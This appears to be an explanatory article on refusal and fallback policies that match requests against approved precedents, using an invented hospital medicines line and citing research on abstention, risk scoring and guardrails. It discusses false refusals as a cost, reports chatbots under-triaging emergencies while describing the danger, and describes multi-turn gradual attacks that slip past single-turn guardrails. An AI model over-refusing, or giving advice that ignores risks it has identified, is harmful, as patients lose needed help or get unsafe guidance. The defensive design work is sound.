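# Refusal and fallback policies based on similarity to approved precedents

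## What a precedent-based answering policy does

A precedent-based answering policy limits a question-answering system, on risky matters, to answers that people have already reviewed. The system compares each new request with earlier requests, each stored with the answer or decision that a responsible person approved for it. Each such pair is a *precedent*. The *precedent store* is the searchable collection of precedents, along with the conditions under which each one holds, the name of its approver and its expiry date. When a new request closely resembles a precedent, the system may use that precedent. Otherwise it does something more cautious, such as asking the user a question, showing a general text, calling a member of staff or refusing.

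Imagine a hospital that runs a medicines line, a chat service for outpatients, for which its pharmacists have approved 400 answers. One Saturday morning three messages arrive. A man asks when the pharmacy closes today. A woman has forgotten her morning blood pressure tablet and asks whether to take it now. Another patient writes that he has just taken his blood pressure tablet twice. (The hospital, the messages and all the numbers attached to them are invented.) Every message goes through the same steps:

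1. The system gives the request a *risk level*, a class that reflects how much harm a wrong answer could do. Opening hours are low risk, the missed tablet is medium and the double dose is high.
2. It searches the store for the precedents nearest in meaning.
3. It computes a *similarity score* for each of them, a number for how close the request is to that precedent.
4. It checks whether the precedent's conditions hold for this user: the same medicine, the same kind of patient, an answer that has not expired.
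5. It compares the score with a *threshold*, the score below which it may not use a precedent. This hospital has set 0.80 for low risk, 0.90 for medium and 0.97 for high.
6. It sends the stored answer, or lets a language model write a new answer with the precedents in view (a guided answer), or takes a *fallback*, which is whatever the hospital has laid down for requests where no precedent may serve.

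A precedent has to pass both step 4 and step 5, so a designer can swap them without changing the result.

The question about closing time scores 0.93 against a stored question on Saturday hours. The entry is current and the score is above the 0.80 threshold, so the man gets the stored answer. The question about the missed tablet scores 0.94 against a precedent about a missed morning dose, which is also above the threshold. But the pharmacists approved that answer only for adults who missed a single dose of one named medicine and noticed the same day, and the woman hasn't said which tablet she takes. The system asks her, and sends the stored answer if her reply fits the conditions.

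The question about a double dose has no precedent of its own, because the pharmacists want to answer those questions themselves. Its nearest neighbour is the same missed-dose precedent, with a score of 0.96. This is below the 0.97 threshold, and the conditions are not met either, so the system calls the duty pharmacist. While the patient waits, he sees a *template*, a fixed text that the hospital approved in advance for a class of requests. In this case, it is a short notice with the emergency number.

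If step 1 had rated the double dose in that last case as medium risk, its score of 0.96 would have passed the threshold. Only the check on conditions would then have prevented a man who had taken two tablets from getting advice about a forgotten one. A *false match* is a match that passes the threshold even though the approved answer does not fit the new request. In a *valid match*, the approved answer is correct and complete for the new request.

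The hospital can reduce false matches by raising its thresholds, but then more users get the fallback. Some of them will get a *refusal*, a fallback that gives no help with the request. A refusal, including a template that offers no help, is a *false refusal* if the system could have answered safely. So the operator has to track both *coverage*, the share of requests that receive a substantive answer, and the *error budget*, the largest share of requests it will allow to receive a wrong stored answer.

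### How closeness becomes a number

Most similarity scores come from embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A trained model produces it, and texts with similar meaning tend to get lists that lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for a drawing. Put the missed-tablet precedent at (4, 3), the double-dose message at (3, 4) and the question about opening hours at (−3, 4), and draw an arrow to each point from the origin. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

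$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

All three arrows have length 5. The cosine between the missed tablet and the double dose is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine between the missed tablet and the opening hours is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, which corresponds to a right angle. A cosine of 1 would mean that the arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths.

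The 0.96 is reasonable as a measure of general closeness of meaning, because both messages are about the same kind of tablet and what to do next. But a high score doesn't mean they should get the same answer.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A low score means that a request is unfamiliar. It is tempting to read it as a danger signal too, and to read a high score as an all-clear. On the medicines line all four combinations turn up:

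| | A wrong answer would do little harm | A wrong answer could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Close to stored precedents | Saturday opening hours: send the stored answer | A double dose just taken: call the pharmacist, even at 0.96 |
| Far from every precedent | Is there somewhere to lock a bicycle?: let a general model answer from the hospital's website, or give the switchboard number | An unlabelled tablet bought abroad, swallowed along with the prescribed one: call the pharmacist |

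A system that relied on similarity alone would handle the opening hours and the unlabelled tablet correctly. It would wrongly refuse the cyclist, and with a single threshold of 0.90 it would treat the double dose as routine. The false refusal is a nuisance, but treating a familiar, dangerous request as routine is worse because it looks like normal service.

Research on classifiers that may abstain offers a good deal of guidance on unfamiliarity but little on danger. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of that research, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because examples with different answers overlap. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. On the medicines line, two precedents at 0.92 with contradictory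 answers would be ambiguity, and a best score of 0.40 would be novelty. Both grounds concern the chance of a mistake. The framework accounts for the harm a mistake would do only through a penalty that has to be supplied from outside. The risk level supplies it, which is why it comes before the search.

### Returning an answer, or guiding a model

So far the system has mostly sent out a precedent's approved text unchanged. In those cases, a pharmacist has read every word the user sees, but the system can still match a question to the wrong precedent, or the entry itself may be wrong.

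In a guided answer, a language model writes a new reply based on similar approved answers. Suppose a patient asks whether a neighbour may collect her prescription, and the precedent store has approved answers for spouses and paid carers but none for neighbours. The system can give the model both answers and have it write a reply consistent with them. The system can then answer more questions, since the store no longer needs an entry for every relationship. However, nobody has approved the new reply, and the model may misjudge which features of the earlier cases mattered.

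In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues propose guiding precedents of this kind for AI systems in general. Each precedent records the type of reply that suits a case, not its wording. They list five types: a warning that the request breaks content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer without specific facts, a detailed answer with them, and a follow-up question. In August 2023 they held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who named the features that decide between these types in requests for legal advice. For a question from a mobile-games company about its legal strategy, the experts wanted to know, for example, where the company operates and whether minors play. A language model then varied the starting case along those features to produce new cases for people to judge. The paper gives worked examples but does not measure whether a model answers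 better with such a repository. Its lists of deciding features would be useful even for stored answers, because step 4 has to check features of this sort.

### Where the idea comes from

The option to give no answer comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a decision under risk and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits him with the first use of rejection in classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between error and rejection rates. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) states the rule simply as rejecting an input if no class reaches a probability of 1 − *t*, where *t* is a chosen number. If *t* is 0.1,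 a machine that gives a smudged digit a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8 leaves it to a clerk, because neither reaches 90%. *t* should be smaller when errors are worse relative to rejections.

Chow assumed that the designer knows all the classes in advance, but an input such as a blot of ink belongs to none of them. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson therefore added the distance reject, which abstains when the input lies too far from every training example. Training an extra class called "unknown" does not work, as Dalitz explains, because nobody can estimate from the training data what that class will contain. A similarity threshold on a precedent store is roughly a distance reject. It also matches what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, a filter that runs before the answering system and shares no information with it. Such a filter works with any answering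 system, and it is clear why a request was or wasn't let through, but the filter cannot learn from the answering system's mistakes.

Chatbots with a fixed set of answers are a closer model. In the simplest design, a question that matches nothing gets a message saying that the chatbot has no answer. The two health chatbots described here try something else first. AIDA, an Italian diabetes chatbot built for the drug company Novo Nordisk, has a similar design to the medicines line. A board of diabetologists, company specialists and a psychologist drafted its questions and answers, 170 of each in the final version (Alloatti, Bosca and colleagues, 2021, *Diabetes and conversational agents*). Linguists wrote 15 rewordings of every question, and a language model learned to match users' messages to the right question. If the model's confidence is below 0.4, the chatbot tries a keyword search. The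 board ruled out all treatment instructions and information about medication, but the list includes a question on how glycosuric drugs work, so the ban was evidently not absolute.

AIDA shows that approved wording alone does not prevent wrong answers. An annotator reviewed 941 messages from November 2020 and marked 394 replies as correct and 291 as errors. The remaining messages were off-topic or raised diabetes questions that the store did not cover. Excluding those, AIDA gave the wrong reply to about 42% of the questions it should have been able to answer, even though experts had written or vetted the answers in its store. The errors were false matches. Users misspelled medical terms, or wrote "blood glucose" when they meant diabetes, and AIDA returned the wrong entry. The figure does not predict how a system built today would perform, because the only annotator had helped to design AIDA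 and language models have improved greatly since 2020.

*A Grounded Well-being Conversational Agent with Multiple Interaction Modes* (Yan and Nakashole, 2021) describes Marie, a prototype that draws its medical answers only from reputable, curated material. When Marie cannot identify the topic with confidence, it asks the user to confirm the most likely one, and offers up to four in turn. That would serve the woman with the missed tablet well. In the planned design, however, a medical question without a stored answer passes to a social chat mode and from there to a generic chatbot, which is the wrong place to send the man with the double dose.

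Solving new problems from old cases is an older idea, which computer scientists developed into a method called case-based reasoning. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) divides the method into four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise the result, and retain whatever may help next time. In its opening example, a physician is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier because the symptoms are similar, not because of hair colour. Reuse may mean applying the old solution directly or modifying it to fit, which corresponds to the distinction between stored and guided answers. A precedent store is stricter about the last step, because a responsible person must approve a newly solved case before it can be reused, whereas case-based reasoning makes it available at once.

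Medicine and law both had early systems of this kind. CASEY used a causal model of heart failure to match patients by the disease states for which there was evidence. HYPO used 33 stored cases to build arguments for both sides of American trade-secret disputes, instead of returning a verdict. Legally similar cases can look very different, a difficulty that cosine similarity does not solve. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes a line of decisions in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as similar to an automobile, because each was dangerous without looking it. HYPO therefore compared cases on 13 legally relevant aspects. The messages about the missed tablet and the double dose present the reverse problem, because they look alike but differ in the one respect that matters.

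### The rival: reasoning from written rules

Instead of using the 400 answers, a hospital could give a capable model written rules and let it reason about each message. One rule could be that if someone has already taken too high a dose, the model must never give advice and must call a pharmacist instead. Feng and colleagues call this kind of policy "constitutional", after Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a model with feedback from another model that applied a list of principles.

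An advantage of a rule about excess doses is that it covers both the unlabelled tablet from abroad and the familiar double dose without needing an earlier message that resembles either. The cyclist also gets an answer, and nobody has to keep hundreds of entries up to date. A model that reads the whole message is less likely to fail because of a misspelled drug name.

Feng and colleagues object that general principles leave too much open when values conflict or communities differ, and they offer cases to complement rules, not replace them. They were writing about the models of 2023, and their objection probably weakens somewhat as models get better at applying rules to particular cases. It is also less relevant to a medicines line, where people mostly agree on what a good outcome is. The stronger argument for precedents there is that a pharmacist can read 400 answers before anyone receives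 them, whereas she can only check a model by testing it with sample messages. But in AIDA, reading the answers in advance did nothing to prevent bad matches. Which approach is safer for a given service therefore depends on whether false matches are rarer than the model's errors of reasoning, and an operator has to measure both.

The medicines line needs written rules in any case. Someone has to define what makes a message high risk, and the system has to apply that definition to messages that resemble none of the stored precedents.

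## Assigning a risk level to a request

The risk level decides which threshold a request has to meet, so a mistake here weakens every later step.

### What the level should measure

The risk level should reflect only how much harm a wrong answer could do. The similarity score and the check on conditions already account for how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the hospital lowers the level of its double-dose questions because they are almost never answered wrongly, it removes the protection that was preventing wrong answers.

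Severity is the obvious starting point for assigning a risk level, and severity scales usually account for reversibility. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the harm that an answer could cause from 1 to 7. Brief discomfort scores 2, meaningful harm with possible recovery scores 4, and death, permanent disability or irreversible damage scores 7. The paper rates likelihood on a separate seven-point scale.

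Urgency matters because it limits the time available to correct a mistake. The hospital can wait until the next day to correct a wrong answer about storing tablets, but a wrong answer about a double dose may cause harm within hours. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) sets out a scoring scheme for medical answers that deliberately rates telling someone with acute symptoms to wait as more severe than sending someone with a harmless complaint to the emergency room.

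The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby. It also describes a chatbot recommending isotretinoin, an acne drug, to a pregnant woman. The medicines line often has no information about who is writing, or for whom.

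Risk also depends on whether the system gives information or takes an action, and even on how it words an answer. In the same scoring scheme, "a typical adult dose of ibuprofen is 400 mg" has severity 1 as background information and severity 2 as an instruction to the patient. Changing the dose of an existing prescription has severity 4, the highest, as does any dosing for children, pregnant women or people with kidney disease. If the medicines line could cancel a repeat prescription by itself, a mistake would take effect without the patient having a chance to read it and hesitate.

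The hospital could turn these criteria into three levels:

| Level | Worst plausible result of a wrong answer | Time to put it right | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Annoyance or a wasted trip | Days | Saturday opening hours, somewhere to lock a bicycle |
| Medium | Passing symptoms, full recovery | Many hours | One forgotten tablet, taking a tablet with food |
| High | Hospital admission, lasting damage or death | Little or none | A double dose, an unlabelled tablet, any dose for a child or in pregnancy, any change to a prescription |

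A request's risk level should be the highest level that any single criterion gives it. If the levels were averaged, a request with one alarming feature and several harmless ones could be rated medium risk.

### "High-risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also has a "high-risk" class, but it applies to whole systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, one way for a system to qualify is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover. The Commission says the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its documentation.

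*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a chatbot for stroke survivors. Regulators will probably leave the chatbot alone if it gives general health information, but advice tailored to a patient may make it a medical device. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and every AI system in class IIa or above is automatically high-risk under the Act. The duties for AI in such products start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

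If the medicines line falls into the high-risk class, the man asking about closing time is using a high-risk system, although his question is still harmless. A provider therefore cannot use the legal class to determine the risk level of a single message. However, a hospital could borrow the severity scale in the medical device rules. A device moves up to class IIb if errors could cause serious deterioration of a patient's health or make surgery necessary, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

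### Rules and classifiers

The simplest way to assign a level is a list of fixed rules. The hospital might raise to high risk any message that contains "overdose", "pregnant" or "chest pain". A pharmacist can read such a list in a few minutes, and the same message always gets the same level. But the list can miss a misspelled drug name, or a message like "had my ramipril and then had it again by mistake", which describes a double dose without using any alarming words.

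Published lists of risky topics help with the drafting. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, drew 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A topic alone does not determine the risk level, since "medical advice" covers questions about both a forgotten tablet and a double dose. Zeng, Yang and colleagues also tested 22 models of the time. The models were less likely to refuse requests for advice in regulated fields, such as healthcare, finance and law, than other risky requests. An operator therefore could not have relied on those models' built-in refusals to catch high-risk medical questions.

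A trained classifier learns the levels from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise a double dose even when the wording is unfamiliar. It needs enough examples of rare, dangerous messages, and the operator has to decide how it should handle uncertain cases. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical classifier with a cautious default, which labels an answer unsafe unless the available context supports calling it safe. MedGuard judges finished answers, so it could not be used in step 1, where no answer exists yet. But step 1 could easily adopt a similar default, treating a message as high risk unless something in it supports a lower level.

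### A language model's own judgment

The operator can also describe the levels to a language model and let it choose. This method handles odd wording best, but some evidence suggests that models judge urgency poorly. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's page for the paper, describes 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each tested under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. The service recommended less urgent care than it should have in 52% of the emergencies. It recommended too much care in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

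The problems arose outside classic emergencies such as stroke. In one case described by DHInsights, the service advised a patient with symptoms of early respiratory failure to wait, even though its own explanation described the danger. A model can evidently identify a risk and still give advice that ignores it.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six language models multiple-choice questions and told them how many points they would get for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the most extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the sensible choice was always to refuse. The models refused only 6 to 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Yet they also refused some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

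The models could do the arithmetic. When asked only about the bet, without the science question, they refused 93 to 99% of the time in that same extreme setting. They struggled when they had to answer the question, judge their own confidence and weigh the penalty all at once. In one example, a model was 95% confident, and a correct answer earned one point while a wrong one lost eight. Answering was worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, but the model declined because the possible loss looked too large.

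Splitting the task into separate model calls, one for each skill, helped when the stakes were high. With the same eight-point penalty, the average score on medical exam questions rose from −0.57 to −0.16, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for refusing every question. The average model would still have scored higher by refusing everything, although the best model reached 0.48. When the stakes were low, splitting the task lowered scores slightly because the models kept refusing questions worth a guess. For such cases, the researchers recommend removing the option to refuse.

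Two reasoning models from early 2025 also needed the split. Current models may well manage without it, but an operator has little reason to depend on that. On the medicines line, a model can propose the level, while ordinary code looks up the threshold and makes the comparison.

An operator needs to test its prompt again on each new model. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues asked three models to identify the risks in ten planned uses of AI in real estate, using a library of 87 known risk patterns. A structured procedure that made the models check each pattern's conditions against the case raised the share of an expert's top risks that Grok found from 53% to 83%. GPT-4o did not benefit, and DeepSeek R1 produced no usable output in any of its 30 runs. The lead author was the only expert, and the models assessed whole projects, so the percentages are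 weak evidence of how well models would assess patients' messages. Still, the models differed enough to suggest that a prompt that works on one may not work on another.

### Predicting which answers experts will reject

A system can learn from feedback which requests tend to get bad answers, instead of judging how dangerous each request is. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, built such a predictor for a language model that clinicians at an academic medical center use inside patients' records. From September 2025 to April 2026 they logged 74,729 interactions, but clinicians had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only 1,196. They kept the first question of each conversation and dropped incomplete records and test traffic, which left 878 labelled questions.

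The predictor is a logistic regression, a statistical model that weighs its inputs and returns a probability. Its inputs are the question's embedding, the clinician's job, the department and which of two language models will answer. All of these are known before the language model answers, so the predictor runs first. The researchers chose its settings using the first 12 weeks of data and tested it on the next 19. During testing, they added each week's feedback to the training data after making that week's predictions.

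Its AUROC was 0.719, which means a randomly chosen rejected question has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

To act on the prediction, an operator needs a cut-off above which the system flags a question. *Precision* is the share of flagged questions that clinicians did reject, and *recall* is the share of all rejected questions that the system flagged. The researchers chose their cut-offs with the F-beta score, which combines the two:

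$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A small β favours precision and a large β favours recall. For each β they took the cut-off with the best score on the validation data and applied it to the test data, where clinicians had rejected 168 of 427 answers:

| β | Questions flagged | Rejections caught | False positives | Precision | Recall |
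|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 135 | 80 | 55 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 263 | 138 | 125 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 346 | 158 | 188 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 415 | 167 | 248 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Unell and colleagues propose the top row for withholding answers, because this would block only three good answers. They propose the bottom two rows, which catch 94 to 99% of rejections, for milder measures such as warnings or extra checks. But at β = 4 the system flags 97% of all questions, so the predictor adds almost nothing over flagging every question, which would catch every rejection with a precision of 0.39. At β = 2 it flags four questions in five, so clinicians would probably soon stop reading the warnings. The top row is more useful, but it misses 146 of the 168 rejections.

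A thumbs-down measures dissatisfaction, which is a poor stand-in for harm. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. A predictor that used only the user's job, department and language model had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.618 for one that used only the text of the question. The predictions therefore seem to depend largely on who is asking and which model answers. To predict errors instead, the hospital would need its pharmacists to label answers as correct or wrong. Even then, the predictor would only estimate the chance of an error, so it could justify extra caution but should never lower a request's risk level.

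### Shifting the cut-off by domain

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a system that adjusts its caution to the subject of the request. Several detectors score the model's response on measures such as safety and confidence, and the system withholds the response if any score is below its cut-off. The base cut-off for safety is 0.80. A medical request adds 0.15, a financial one 0.12 and an educational one 0.05, while casual conversation subtracts 0.05 and creative writing 0.10. A medical response therefore needs a safety score of at least 0.95, and a creative one at least 0.70.

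The researchers report that adaptive cut-offs reduced false positives from 15% to 2% for medical requests and from 25% to 3% for creative writing, compared with a fixed cut-off of 0.60. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because raising the medical cut-off from 0.60 to 0.95 should make the system withhold more harmless answers. The researchers attribute the fall to adaptive cut-offs leaving room for clinical vocabulary and fictional conflict, but that would fit lower cut-offs, and even the one for creative writing went up. The test also seems to have been small, since the total number of false positives fell from 15 to 3. In a separate strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt, but half of what it blocked was harmless.

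Shifting the cut-off by domain is too coarse for the medicines line. Nearly all its messages are medical, so a message about a forgotten tablet would get the same cut-off as one about a double dose.

The system also gives each user a trust score, which lowers the cut-off for people with a good record. That may make sense against abuse, but it makes no sense for a double dose, because two tablets are as dangerous for a patient with a good record as for anyone else.

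### When a conversation changes the level

A risk level based on a single message can be wrong when the danger comes from several messages combined. For example, someone might ask the medicines line for the usual dose of a tablet, then whether it is safe to crush it into food, and finally whether it works for a person who weighs 15 kilos. Each question alone might be rated medium risk, but together they suggest that the person is about to give an adult's medicine to a small child.

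Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this pattern formally. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ on its own, and $G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1})$ its score given all earlier turns. Risk has accumulated in a harmful conversation if

$$\max_i g(t_i)<\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1})\ge\theta,$$

where τ is the cut-off for single turns and θ the one for the conversation. No turn raises an alarm by itself, but at least one does in context. Their detector follows how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information has built up and whether the model's refusals are weakening.

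The detector was trained on artificial conversations and tested on 972 others: 750 gradual attacks and 222 harmless chats. It reached an AUROC of 0.919. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model that read the whole transcript, reached 0.997, while another, Llama Guard 3, reached 0.695. An operator might therefore start by giving its risk check the full conversation at every turn, and build a special detector only if that fails. However, the risky conversations in the test were attacks, and a worried parent who reveals the facts bit by bit may look different.

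Explicit triggers are easier to audit. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, use four in a system that researches and writes reports:

- severity has risen over recent stages without falling in between;
- high severity has occurred at least twice within a set window;
- a person has just stepped in;
- the text contains a term from a list of very high risks.

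Any one of them switches the system to a stricter mode, in which it needs more confidence than usual to decide without asking a person. The system also looks up similar past cases before it assigns a severity, and it becomes more cautious if it finds a risky one. On the medicines line, that lookup should only be able to raise a level. Otherwise the double-dose request could be rated "medium" because it resembles the missed-dose precedent.

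New facts should usually be allowed to raise the risk level but not lower it. If the woman with the missed tablet mentions that she is pregnant, her question becomes high risk. If the man who took two tablets adds that he feels fine, the level should stay where it is, because the effects of an overdose can take time to appear. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that when a case description played down the symptoms, the odds of ChatGPT Health shifting towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. If such reassurance lowered the level, patients who want to skip the wait for a pharmacist would also soon learn to write that they feel fine.

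The duty pharmacist should be able to lower the risk level, for instance after establishing that the man had taken a vitamin twice. The level should also apply only to the current matter, so that his next question, about Monday's opening hours, starts at low again. If the level could never fall, nearly every request would be rated high risk after a long conversation.

### What a missed level costs

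Suppose the medicines line receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 (5%) are high risk. A classifier that catches 90% of the high-risk requests finds 450 and misses 50. Those 50 then need a similarity score of only 0.90, or even 0.80, instead of 0.97.

Suppose 25 of the 50 patients have a nearest precedent that passes the looser threshold but doesn't fit, and the check on conditions stops 80% of those cases. Five patients then get wrong answers. Across all 10,000 requests, that is an error rate of 0.05%, which would look excellent even though each of the five errors could put someone in hospital. The hospital therefore needs a separate error budget for high-risk requests, and it has to count those requests by their true risk level, including the ones the classifier missed.

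The hospital can make the classifier more sensitive. If it catches 98% of high-risk requests, it misses only ten. But suppose the share of the other 9,500 requests that it wrongly rates as high risk rises from 5% to 20%, or from 475 to 1,900. For each additional high-risk request it catches, about 36 more harmless ones face the strictest threshold, and many of them will go to a pharmacist or receive a template response.

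Adding a different method and taking the higher of the two risk levels may have a smaller downside. If a keyword list and a classifier each missed 10% of high-risk requests independently, together they would miss 1%, or five of the 500. In practice they will miss more, because both often miss the same ordinary-looking messages. These messages also tend to lie close to an ordinary precedent, so probably more than the assumed half of them would pass the looser threshold.

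## Scoring how close a request is to earlier ones

Once a request has a risk level, the system searches for the nearest precedents and measures how near they are. Some scores show the hospital whether any precedent is close, while others show only whether the approved examples are closer than the forbidden ones, which can be true even when all of them are far away.

### From cosine to distance

The cosine formula works for embeddings of any size, with sums that run over all the numbers in each list. Many systems divide every embedding by its length before storing it. This makes it a *unit vector*, an arrow of length 1, so the formula's denominator is 1 and only the sum of products remains. The missed-tablet precedent at (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), the double-dose message at (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, as before.

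Some search software reports the straight-line distance between the tips of the two arrows instead. For unit vectors, the cosine determines this distance:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

A cosine of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.2 and therefore a distance of 0.447. Both measures put the precedents in the same order, except that a high cosine means a small distance. A third convention, *cosine distance*, is simply 1 minus the cosine. On the medicines line, the three compare as follows:

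| | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for low risk | 0.80 | 0.632 | 0.20 |
| Threshold for medium risk | 0.90 | 0.447 | 0.10 |
| Threshold for high risk | 0.97 | 0.245 | 0.03 |
| Missed tablet and double dose | 0.96 | 0.283 | 0.04 |
| Missed tablet and opening hours | 0 | 1.414 | 1 |

An operator has to know which measure the software uses. If the hospital typed its medium-risk limit of 0.447 into a program that uses cosine distance, the program would accept precedents with a cosine as low as 0.553.

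### How far is too far

The simplest test of unfamiliarity is to look up the nearest stored examples and check whether they are near enough. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed this test for image recognition. They turn each image into a unit vector $z$, sort the stored examples by distance from it and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$:

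$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

An input counts as unfamiliar if $r_k$ exceeds a fixed limit. Sun and colleagues choose the limit so that most familiar inputs, for instance 95%, fall within it. The method assumes nothing about how the stored examples are distributed and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The hospital could take past messages that its pharmacists agree the store covers, measure the distance from each one to its nearest precedent, and set the limit so that 95% of them fall within it. The system would then turn away about 5% of the requests it could have answered from the store. But the hospital still wouldn't know how many requests the store doesn't cover would get through.

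In the image tests, a limit that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 29% of pictures from other collections. A network that had learned to place pictures of the same class close together reduced this to 11%. But when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection similar to the one used in training, 39% passed. These percentages don't apply to patients' messages, but the pattern probably does, because a distance test is bound to be least reliable for requests that resemble a precedent without being covered by it.

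The choice of $k$ depends on how the store is organised. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ on a set of 50,000 training images. With 400 approved answers and one stored question for each, the hospital should use $k=1$, because a request needs only one suitable precedent. With $k=5$, a perfect match could fail because the fifth-nearest question is about something else. But with $k=1$, a single badly worded or misfiled entry can make a whole group of requests look familiar. If the store held 15 rewordings of each question, as the diabetes chatbot AIDA did, the hospital could use $k=3$, so that a request would have to resemble several of them.

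Familiarity is also a weaker predictor of errors than one might expect. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) trained a selector to decide when a model should decline a question about a picture. Adding the nearest-neighbour distance as an input to the selector raised the share of questions the model could answer with at most 1% errors from 19.05% to 19.92%, but lowered the share with at most 5% errors from 41.83% to 41.78%. The selector already had access to the model's internal representations, so the distance may have added little new information. The distance is more useful in a precedent store without such a selector, but the separate check on conditions is still necessary.

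### Letting the neighbours vote

A store can also contain examples of requests that the system must not answer. The system can then let the nearest examples vote on a new request. Each neighbour $i$ has a label $y_i$, which is 0 if people allowed the request and 1 if they rejected it. Its vote has weight $w_i=1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the new request, so closer neighbours count for more:

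$$s=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

The result is a risk score between 0 and 1. Suppose a message lies at cosine distance 0.10 from an allowed example and at 0.20 and 0.40 from two rejected ones. The weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, and the score is 7.5/17.5 = 0.43. The allowed example outweighs the two rejected ones combined because it is closer to the message.

A request can get a low risk score without resembling any stored example. For the patient who swallowed an unlabelled tablet bought abroad, suppose the three nearest examples are all allowed ones, at cosine distances of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Their weights are 1.11, 1.09 and 1.05, but every label is 0, so the numerator and the risk score are both 0. This is the best possible score, even though nothing in the store is similar to the patient's message.

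The reason is that the vote uses only relative distances. If every distance doubles, every weight halves, and the factor cancels out of the fraction. In the mixed example, neighbours at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 would again give 0.43. A policy that requires a close precedent therefore needs a limit on the distance itself. With $d_{\min}$ for the distance to the nearest approved precedent, the rule becomes

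$$\text{use the precedent only if}\quad d_{\min}\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad s\le\tau,$$

where δ is the largest acceptable distance and τ the largest acceptable risk score. The limit δ stops the message about the foreign tablet. The limit τ stops a message that lies close to an approved example but closer still to several rejected ones.

### Comparing with approved or with forbidden examples

An operator can also skip approved examples and check only whether a request resembles things the system must refuse. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented rejection, in which the operator adds flagged documents describing harmful intentions to the kind of database that many chatbots already search for background material. If a user's question retrieves flagged documents, the system refuses. Class-RAG, a related design, instead gives the retrieved examples to a model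 that makes the decision.

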